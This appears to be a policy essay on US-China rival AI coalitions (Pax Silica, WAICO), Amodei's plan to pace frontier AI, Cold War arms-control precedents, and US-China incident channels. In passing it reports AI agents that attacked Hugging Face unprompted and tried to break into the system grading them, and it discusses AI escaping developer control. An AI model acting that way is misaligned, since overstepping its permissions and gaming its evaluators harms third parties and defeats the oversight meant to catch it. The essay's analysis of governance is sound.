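Open models offer some protection because another company can run the same file, but Beijing may not keep publishing its best ones. *Superpower AI Rivalry Reshapes Global Technology Governance* (Hutagalung, 2026) treats Chinese limits on exporting frontier models and American attempts to stop imports of Chinese AI as parts of one trend, in which both powers now try to deny critical technology to others.

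### The Belt and Road comparison

SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has financed and built ports, railways and power stations abroad since 2013. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or spread Chinese standards.

Chinese officials describe WAICO and the Belt and Road in similar language. They have long promoted the Belt and Road with the slogan "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the same phrase among the principles of the WAICO agreement. They also describe both AI and the Belt and Road as international public goods. People's Daily (2026) reports that over three-quarters of the world's countries have joined the Belt and Road, with more than 4,000 projects worth over $1 trillion. That is an average of roughly $250 million a project, about as much as the US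 government has announced for the entire Pax Silica Fund.

A port is only partly a public good, because it has an owner and may come with debt. In 2017, while struggling with debt, Sri Lanka negotiated alone with China and leased the port of Hambantota to a Chinese state company for 99 years. Critics of the Belt and Road cite this lease, while defenders answer that Sri Lanka owed most of its foreign debt to other lenders.

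WAICO's members could get better deals by negotiating together. They might, for example, agree on common terms for buying data centres, which would make it harder for China to offer each government a different deal. But WAICO will also match members that need technology with members that supply it, which could still lead to bilateral contracts whose terms the Council never sees. The first contracts will therefore be better evidence of whether WAICO is hegemony in disguise than the agreement is.

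The Belt and Road's history also suggests that China gains only limited loyalty from the infrastructure it provides. A Chinese company has run the Greek port of Piraeus for ten years, and Greece still signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026. Italy left the Belt and Road in 2023, Panama announced its departure in 2025, and both have since joined Pax Silica. However, Panama was under heavy American pressure over its canal, so its change of sides is as much evidence of American influence as of Chinese weakness.

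### Open membership and the UN

Chinese officials reply that any state may join WAICO and that the organisation supports the UN. Open membership means that WAICO is not an exclusive club, but it doesn't rule out hegemony, since an organisation can admit everyone and still do what its strongest member wants. Sceptical states could, however, limit that member's influence by joining. If the EU's 27 countries joined the present 38 members, those 27 could block any Council decision by themselves.

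The claim about the UN has some support. At the launch Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of GAIGI, though he also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Golestan Sally Radwan, chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, still hoped for an invitation to take part, and noted in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) that the work so far was mainly between countries. China has more freedom supporting the UN's goals from outside than it would have under UN rules, and the UN's endorsement gives the UN no control.

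### Views from the countries in between

Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads a centre for AI training in Africa and teaches at Jomo Kenyatta University in Kenya, welcomed WAICO in the same collection. Kenya and his university already belong to a UN-supported network for AI training that includes Fudan University in Shanghai, and he thought this would speed up cooperation. Chinese state television interviewed these guests at a Shanghai conference and Fudan selected the remarks, so the lack of criticism is unsurprising. In a Pakistani newspaper column, *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, Khalid (2026) also presents the organisation as a way for poorer countries to claim control over their own technology.

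In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane wrote that imported Western AI holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. She was criticising Western companies, but her argument also applies to China, because African countries that bought from Huawei instead would still depend on foreign technology. By this standard, a course that trains Kenyan engineers could be worth more than a data centre that only foreigners can repair.

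The Chilean scholars Carlos Fortin, Jorge Heine and Carlos Ominami recommend "active non-alignment" for Latin America, in which governments would refuse to side automatically with Washington or Beijing and would judge each question by their own interests. The founding texts of both groups allow this, but Washington's draft letter would not. Durante takes a similarly practical view of South-East Asia, arguing that the growth of Pax Silica depends on real financing and joint procurement, which makes membership worth only what the group delivers.

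On paper, WAICO gives its members more protection against its leader than Pax Silica does, but it has not yet had to honour those protections. In the table, "Settled" marks questions that can already be answered from the groups' texts and current rules, and "Open" marks those that depend on how the groups later act.

| Question | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | **Settled:** Washington writes the export laws that matter most. **Open:** whether partners get a say in them. | **Settled:** China initiated the organisation, and its Council makes the decisions. **Open:** whose proposals the Council adopts. |
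| Do the rules bind the leader? | **Settled:** the declaration binds nobody, and Washington can change its own controls alone. **Open:** whether it will give up sales that it asks partners to forgo. | **Settled:** the agreement will bind China like any other member, but it demands little. **Open:** whether China obeys a decision it opposed. |
| Can members block decisions? | **Settled:** there are no votes, though a member can decline to take part. **Open:** how Washington treats those that decline. | **Settled:** more than a third of the members voting can block a decision. **Open:** whether members that need China's help will vote against it. |
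| Can members leave cheaply? | **Settled:** leaving has no legal cost. **Open:** whether a country that leaves keeps its access to chips. | **Settled:** a member must give a year's notice and pay what it owes. **Open:** how easily it can replace Chinese infrastructure. |
| Who gains materially? | **Settled:** the separate US export programme favours American-made hardware. **Open:** how much investment reaches partners. | **Settled:** China has promised training and weather systems to developing countries. **Open:** which companies win the contracts, and on what terms. |

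## Can a coalition make AI safer while its rival stays outside?

A coalition of democracies could treat its members fairly and still do little for safety, because an AI system that goes wrong in one country can do damage in all the others. Amodei and others who want democracies to go first accept this. They expect a few like-minded governments to agree on standards for frontier AI sooner than the whole world could, test them on their own companies, and then bring in other countries.

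### Why start with a small group

A small coalition should act faster because it has fewer interests to reconcile, and most of the companies it needs to regulate are in one country. *America First*, an essay that treats the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model, examines whether Washington could control the pace of AI progress alone. The AI Futures Project, which published *How to pace the US frontier*, had earlier proposed a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now thinks starting at home may be better.

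Governments that trust each other can also share findings they would never publish. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, other governments need to know how, but a full public description would also help terrorists. The first standards will probably contain mistakes, and a small coalition can correct them faster than a global treaty body could.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good precedent. Two dozen countries signed it in 1987. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they agreed to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually followed. But no government hoped to dominate others by producing these chemicals, so the holdouts had much less reason to resist than China has with AI.

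People inside the AI companies also want shared rules. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has "shared safety bars". By then, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

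### The three steps of Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, gives the fullest version of the argument for starting small. Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

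His first step is to put evaluators inside the companies. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as the research group METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the access is permanent.

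Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to a voluntary scheme, because an evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it but can't fine the company or stop a training run. Amodei partly anticipates this objection by asking governments to make the evaluators compulsory.

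In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not happen in strict order.

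Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* how much work the second step still requires. The companies have not agreed on what to limit, which could be model capabilities, research compute, or the share of resources devoted to new systems. They would then need a way to check compliance and a government willing to bind any company that refused. Leicht warns that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer stayed out.

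### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei argues that any slowdown by democracies should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the slowdown went further, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and might come to dominate democracies militarily.

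This limit is a problem for the plan. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, but VandeHei put the American lead at only about half a year. Democracies acting alone could therefore gain perhaps half of the one-year delay. Amodei expects tighter controls on China to widen the lead over three to five years, but he also estimates that very dangerous swarms could arrive within one year. He may therefore need an agreement with China much sooner than its place at the end of his list suggests.

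The lead is also a crude measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities Amodei means. One country could have the better model while the other has more robots and factories. A slowdown in which the United States lost its lead on a mathematics test would matter less than one that left it unable to stop Chinese cyberattacks.

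In November, Amodei turned the plan into proposals for American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He still wants Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

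The speed limit is the most concrete of these. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the rule's effect on two milestones, assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
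|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, the longer waiting period would use up 58% to 83% of a six-month lead by the second milestone, assuming that Chinese companies kept to their own schedule. Chinese companies might fall behind that schedule, because those that distil American models would have to wait longer for better ones to copy.

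Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would be a convincing signal because the United States would be sacrificing progress, but Beijing could use the time to catch up and refuse to negotiate.

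Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China by saying Washington has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chip controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein would use economic pressure differently, to get a deal that limits both countries. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington should threaten to throttle trade.

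Chip controls give Beijing a reason to negotiate only if coalition members promise to ease them once China accepts limits that members can check. Amodei's phrase about holding the line suggests he would keep the controls. In December, he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

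### Jordan Ryan's objection

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, objected to Amodei's coalition in June, before the pacing plan existed. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for governments to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. But he gives three reasons for thinking that the international half of the proposal doesn't match the risks it describes.

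He first points out that the risks cross borders. A biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to a coalition. Many developing countries would be especially exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyberdefences. Yet these countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as possible recipients of the coalition's benefits.

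Ryan also argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risk is, including those whose governments the coalition doesn't trust. His last reason, which Chinese officials also give, is that rules need the consent of those they bind. Democracies claim authority because the people they govern have a say, and he thinks they weaken this claim when they write rules for others who have no say in them.

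The first reason shows who would suffer from a disaster, but not who has to act to prevent one. If a dangerous model is in California, American law can protect people in Lagos without a global treaty. The argument about inspection is stronger against a permanent coalition than against one that is only starting, since for now the most capable models are mostly inside the coalition. Consent matters most once a coalition asks outsiders to follow its rules, as Amodei would eventually have it do.

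Ryan makes four proposals. The UN General Assembly would open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Designers would draw on decades of arms control to create checks that work between rivals who barely trust each other. A body with broader legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary, with the UN working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

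The last proposal would be the hardest to carry out because Washington and Beijing would have to let an outside body hold back their most valuable technology, and neither has shown any willingness to do so. Work on verification could start before the two governments decide whether to accept such a body. It would also help a small coalition, whose members have to check on each other.

Ryan concedes that verification has failed before. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to add checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

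He concludes that governments should start designing checks for AI early. The failure of a nearly universal negotiation supports those who would start with fewer countries, but their case is weakened because the government that ended it was a leading democracy and would also lead Amodei's coalition. Inspectors in an AI laboratory would face much the same difficulty, because dangerous and harmless work use the same equipment, and anyone who looked closely enough to tell them apart would see trade secrets.

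### Accidents in members' own laboratories

A coalition can do most about accidents in its own members' laboratories, and it can act on these without China's agreement. The attack on Hugging Face was one such accident. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for their group's success and tried to break into the system grading them. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An evaluator with access to internal records might have noticed the behaviour earlier, and a regulator could have made the company fix it before training continued.

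Most of this work depends on American law, since the leading companies are American. Allies can help by lending expert testers and by refusing to host laboratories trying to avoid the rules. The need for such refusals is a practical reason to include the Gulf monarchies in a coalition, because a strict American law would achieve less if a company could do its riskiest training in Abu Dhabi. Congress could, however, write the law to cover American companies everywhere.

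Even with good access, members would still face the scientific problem of making AI safe. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and found no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Members could therefore follow their common standards carefully and still have an accident, which is an argument for slowing down as well as testing.

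### Misuse of openly released models

A coalition has less control over the misuse of open models. It can require its own developers to test a model before publishing it and forbid publication if the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But a criminal in a member country can download an equally capable model from a developer outside the coalition. The coalition can't recall that model, and chip controls do little to stop anyone from using it.

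Members can still use their lead to prepare. If open Chinese models trail the best closed American ones by about six months, tests on the American models show what criminals will be able to do half a year later. In that time, software companies can repair flaws, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview, and laboratories that make DNA to order can improve their checks on customers. But if a coalition shared its warnings and defensive work only among members, the countries Ryan describes as most exposed, including their hospitals, would remain unprotected, and attackers could use computers there to reach targets elsewhere.

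To stop dangerous models from being published at all, the coalition would need an agreement that included China. The two sides have some common interest. According to Shultz, Amodei said in a television interview that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Such a treaty would not by itself restrict open models, though, and Beijing would lose some influence abroad if it withheld them.

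### Loss of control in a non-member's system

The hardest case for a coalition is an AI system that escapes its developers' control in a country outside it. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei himself predicts that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Shultz doubts that American companies are so careful, given how many incidents they have reported. If Amodei is right about the Chinese projects, the world would face those risks even if the coalition's own systems were perfectly safe.

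Export controls may delay such an accident by slowing Chinese developers, but they can't make Chinese systems safer, and they may make the developers less willing to discuss what went wrong. Publishing safety methods could do more good, because Chinese companies expect to build on American alignment work, according to Chorzempa. Coalition members would want to hold back methods that also make models more capable, but they would gain nothing from hiding a better way to detect deception or shut down a runaway agent.

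A coalition also needs to know what is happening outside it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes between checks that one country can make alone and those that need both sides. A government can look for large data centres with satellites and estimate their electricity use without the other country's permission. To learn what the chips are training, it would probably need inspectors, or monitoring equipment that the other country agreed to install. Singer warns that the science of such checks is at an early stage.

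Beijing has rejected pacing, but Singer thinks that could change if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A coalition could make such a change easier by publishing detailed accounts of its members' accidents, which Chinese researchers could check against their own systems. These accounts would cause the coalition some embarrassment and might show others how to repeat any attacks they describe.

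### Three precedents from the Cold War

Governments facing similar choices during the Cold War tried a coalition against a rival, a small club that included the rival, and a treaty open to nearly everyone.

| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1949; ended in 1994 | After India's nuclear test in 1974 | In force since 1970 |
| Members | United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan | Seven exporters at first, including the Soviet Union; 48 governments now, including China | About 190 states |
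| Legal force | Informal agreement | Voluntary guidelines | Treaty |
| What members or inspectors check | Sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc | Whether buyers of nuclear technology accept inspection | Nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons |
| The rival's part | Target | Joint author of the rules | Joint author of the rules |

**CoCom**, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest of the three to Amodei's supply-chain policy. Its members met in Paris to negotiate lists of technologies, such as computers and metalworking machines, and each government then controlled its own companies' exports. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites the American official in charge of defence export controls, who estimated in 1978 that controls aimed at Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead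 of two to five years.

The controls had serious gaps. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had broken the rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. CoCom's lists also tended to grow, because almost any advanced technology has some military use, and allies were less willing to enforce the longer lists.

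*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag largely to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. China's companies can make good use of such technology. They also trade with all of America's allies, which gives those allies more to lose from enforcing controls. CoCom had no means of making Soviet technology safer. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, while the controls were in full force. Other governments needed the Soviet Union's signature on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which they adopted together five months later.

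The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An exporter that demanded inspections risked losing the sale to one that didn't, so the main exporters agreed on common conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union could both join because neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons. Since 1992, members have generally required a buyer without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities.

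The group's guidelines made it harder to buy a whole nuclear programme openly, but they didn't stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, whose network got many of its parts through companies in member countries. In 2008, members exempted India from their own rules at the urging of the United States. Many developing countries have complained that the group works like a cartel, and Chinese officials now make a similar complaint about chip controls.

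A similar club for AI would include China and the few other countries that can produce highly capable models or the hardware they depend on. Members might agree not to publish models that failed a shared test for biological weapons risk. But a model is a file, which is harder to trace than the reactors and other heavy equipment that nuclear exporters sold. China also gains customers and goodwill from its open models, whereas the Soviet Union gained little from letting its clients build bombs.

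Including the rival can also stop a club from working. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia among its 42 members and lets each government decide its own exports. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did better in its early years because its members agreed on what they wanted to prevent. An AI club that included both Washington and Beijing would need a similarly narrow aim.

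Ryan's preferred precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors measure stocks, compare them with each government's declarations, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal between visits.

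In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American alliances also reduced the need for countries such as West Germany and Japan to build their own bombs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

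The treaty fits Ryan's argument less well than he suggests. He rightly says that its designers meant it for rivals as well as friends, but it requires inspection only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites the IAEA may visit. The greatest dangers from frontier AI are in the leading countries' laboratories, so a treaty on the same pattern would exempt the states that most need inspection. Washington and Moscow began intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites only in 1988, under a separate bilateral treaty.

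AI inspectors would also have less to measure than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. The nearest equivalent is chips, which inspectors could count, but the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. The number of chips needed for a given level of capability also falls as methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

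### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a forum that would include both leading powers from the start. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to secure it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that his government will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

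The compact would have four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". The AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

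These aims cover accidents, misuse and loss of control. They resemble what Amodei wants from his coalition, except that they don't include chip controls. The G20 is also better balanced than either rival group. Of its 19 member countries, nine had joined Pax Silica by August 2026 and five had signed the WAICO treaty. The other five (Canada, France, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) had done neither. The EU and the African Union are members too, so African countries other than South Africa would at least be represented as a group.

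The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either Washington or Beijing could weaken the compact until it required nothing new. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, stresses that Britain needs both on board. Britain got both to sign a general declaration on the risks of frontier AI at its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. But it has since joined Pax Silica and its inner group on technology security, which may make it harder for Burnham to persuade Beijing that the compact isn't an American project. A requirement to report serious accidents would be a modest place to start, because governments could adopt it without agreeing on chips or on who should lead.

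## What Washington and Beijing have agreed while leading rival groups

Washington and Beijing, whose support Britain needs, have talked about AI on and off since 2024. In the autumn of 2026, when Washington already led Pax Silica and Beijing led WAICO, they agreed on a regular dialogue, a line for reporting accidents and, by the American account, a limit on military AI. This suggests that rival groups don't necessarily prevent cooperation on safety. However, none of the commitments is detailed, and a single official is the only source for the one on military AI.

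### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They cooperated more at the UN that year, where China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

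In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. This was easy to promise because neither government was known to want a computer to make that decision, and neither gave the other a way to check.

Neither rival group existed in 2024, so that year is a rough baseline for judging what the groups have changed. It can't be used to judge chip controls, because Washington was already withholding advanced chips from China.

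### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, the first on AI since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but doesn't mention AI.

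Academics in both countries still thought the summit had changed something. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits it with a more pragmatic approach to AI. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more guarded and thought it uncertain whether the new channels for dialogue would achieve much.

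The talks took place just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they were part of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the American side, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva. Including AI safety in trade consultations gave it a place in the busiest channel between the two governments, but also made it something to bargain over alongside soybeans and tariffs.

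At the end of the visit, both governments published the same two promises in nearly the same words, which suggests that they had negotiated the wording. The report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both versions, which promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wanted the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wanted it "in November 2026".

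The two governments also use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that superintelligence, as researchers use the term, doesn't exist yet.

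By early December neither government seems to have reported a separate November session of the dialogue. They may count Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen as that session, since Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue.

### A line for reporting accidents

The incident channel is the most useful of the commitments. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have traced the attack to American computers and might well have suspected the US government. A quick message through the channel, with word that a company had lost control of its agents and a list of the systems they had reached, could have helped the bank defend itself and stopped Beijing from retaliating.

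It is still unclear when either side would have to send such a message. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident, although American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that nobody has said what information each side would give the other. Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

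Officials could easily check that the line works by sending test messages. It would be much harder to tell whether the other government had kept quiet about an accident, because silence could also mean that nothing had happened. Beijing could spot an unreported accident more easily than Washington, since American companies and outside evaluators have published reports of many accidents, which Chinese officials can compare with the alerts they receive. Chinese companies would have to publish more before Washington could do the same.

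The channel also links only Washington and Beijing. If agents from a Chinese laboratory attacked hospitals in Germany or Kenya, it would not oblige Beijing to warn anyone except Washington. Other members of Pax Silica and WAICO would depend on their group's leader to pass the warning on, and neither group's founding text requires the leader to do so.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was quick to write that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. CBS News found no major breakthrough in the summit, though analysts told it that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Xinhua also lists a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries will conclude "as soon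 as possible", which could matter if an AI accident involved weapons.

### Ten days in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to share ways of keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange could help both countries without slowing either down. But this was an American expectation, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention an exchange.

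Five days later, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic had complained in May about this gap in the export controls.

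The timing may have had more to do with American politics than with a wish to show strength before a summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting as taking place amid a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had abruptly resigned over his links to an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also differed over chip restrictions.

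Xi went ahead with the meeting. He greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and on 19 November they talked for about an hour. According to Xinhua's full Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Xinhua also reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Its account uses the Chinese word for superintelligence only in Trump's remarks, and uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's.

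Washington and Beijing agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan is for the whole relationship, and Xinhua doesn't say whether it will cover AI.

On the same day, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports. A government can share warnings with a rival and still refuse to let an international body regulate its companies. But his position leaves little room for a deal on pacing, which would have to limit what American companies do.

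The "minimum guardrails" are the least certain part of the Shenzhen outcome. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance, a business news site, which doesn't say who used it or what the guardrails would be. BigGo Finance also reports that the two sides agreed to maintain their trade truce, but Reuters wrote two days later that its fate would probably depend on their next meeting. Xinhua's account doesn't mention guardrails. The phrase may be a loose summary of what the leaders said about human control, so it is weak evidence of a separate agreement.

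Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on a **pledge on military AI**, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. In the same interview he gave a broad version, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and a narrower one, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own targets in a border skirmish would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrower one.

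"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. A satellite can detect a missile launch but can't show whether a person approved it. The two militaries could compare their rules for approving attacks, or keep secure records to show each other after an incident, but there is no sign that they have discussed either.

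Xinhua's account doesn't include the pledge. Bessent may still be right, because governments often leave things out of their summaries, and Xi's line about human control would cover weapons if taken literally. The Chinese government has also called for prudence in military AI since GAIGI. But neither country endorsed the declaration on military AI at A Coruña earlier in the year, so a written version of the pledge from Beijing would be much stronger evidence than an American interview.

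| Commitment | Who announced it | Do both governments' texts agree? | Is it written down? | How could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments | Yes | Yes, in each government's account | Hardly at all from outside |
| Talks on AI (May 2026) | Press reports | The American fact sheet doesn't mention them | No joint text | By whether officials meet; they did in September |
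| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments | Yes, except for the name and "by" or "in" November | Yes | By whether sessions take place |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments | Yes, except for the name | Yes, in one sentence | Test messages; unreported accidents are hard to detect |
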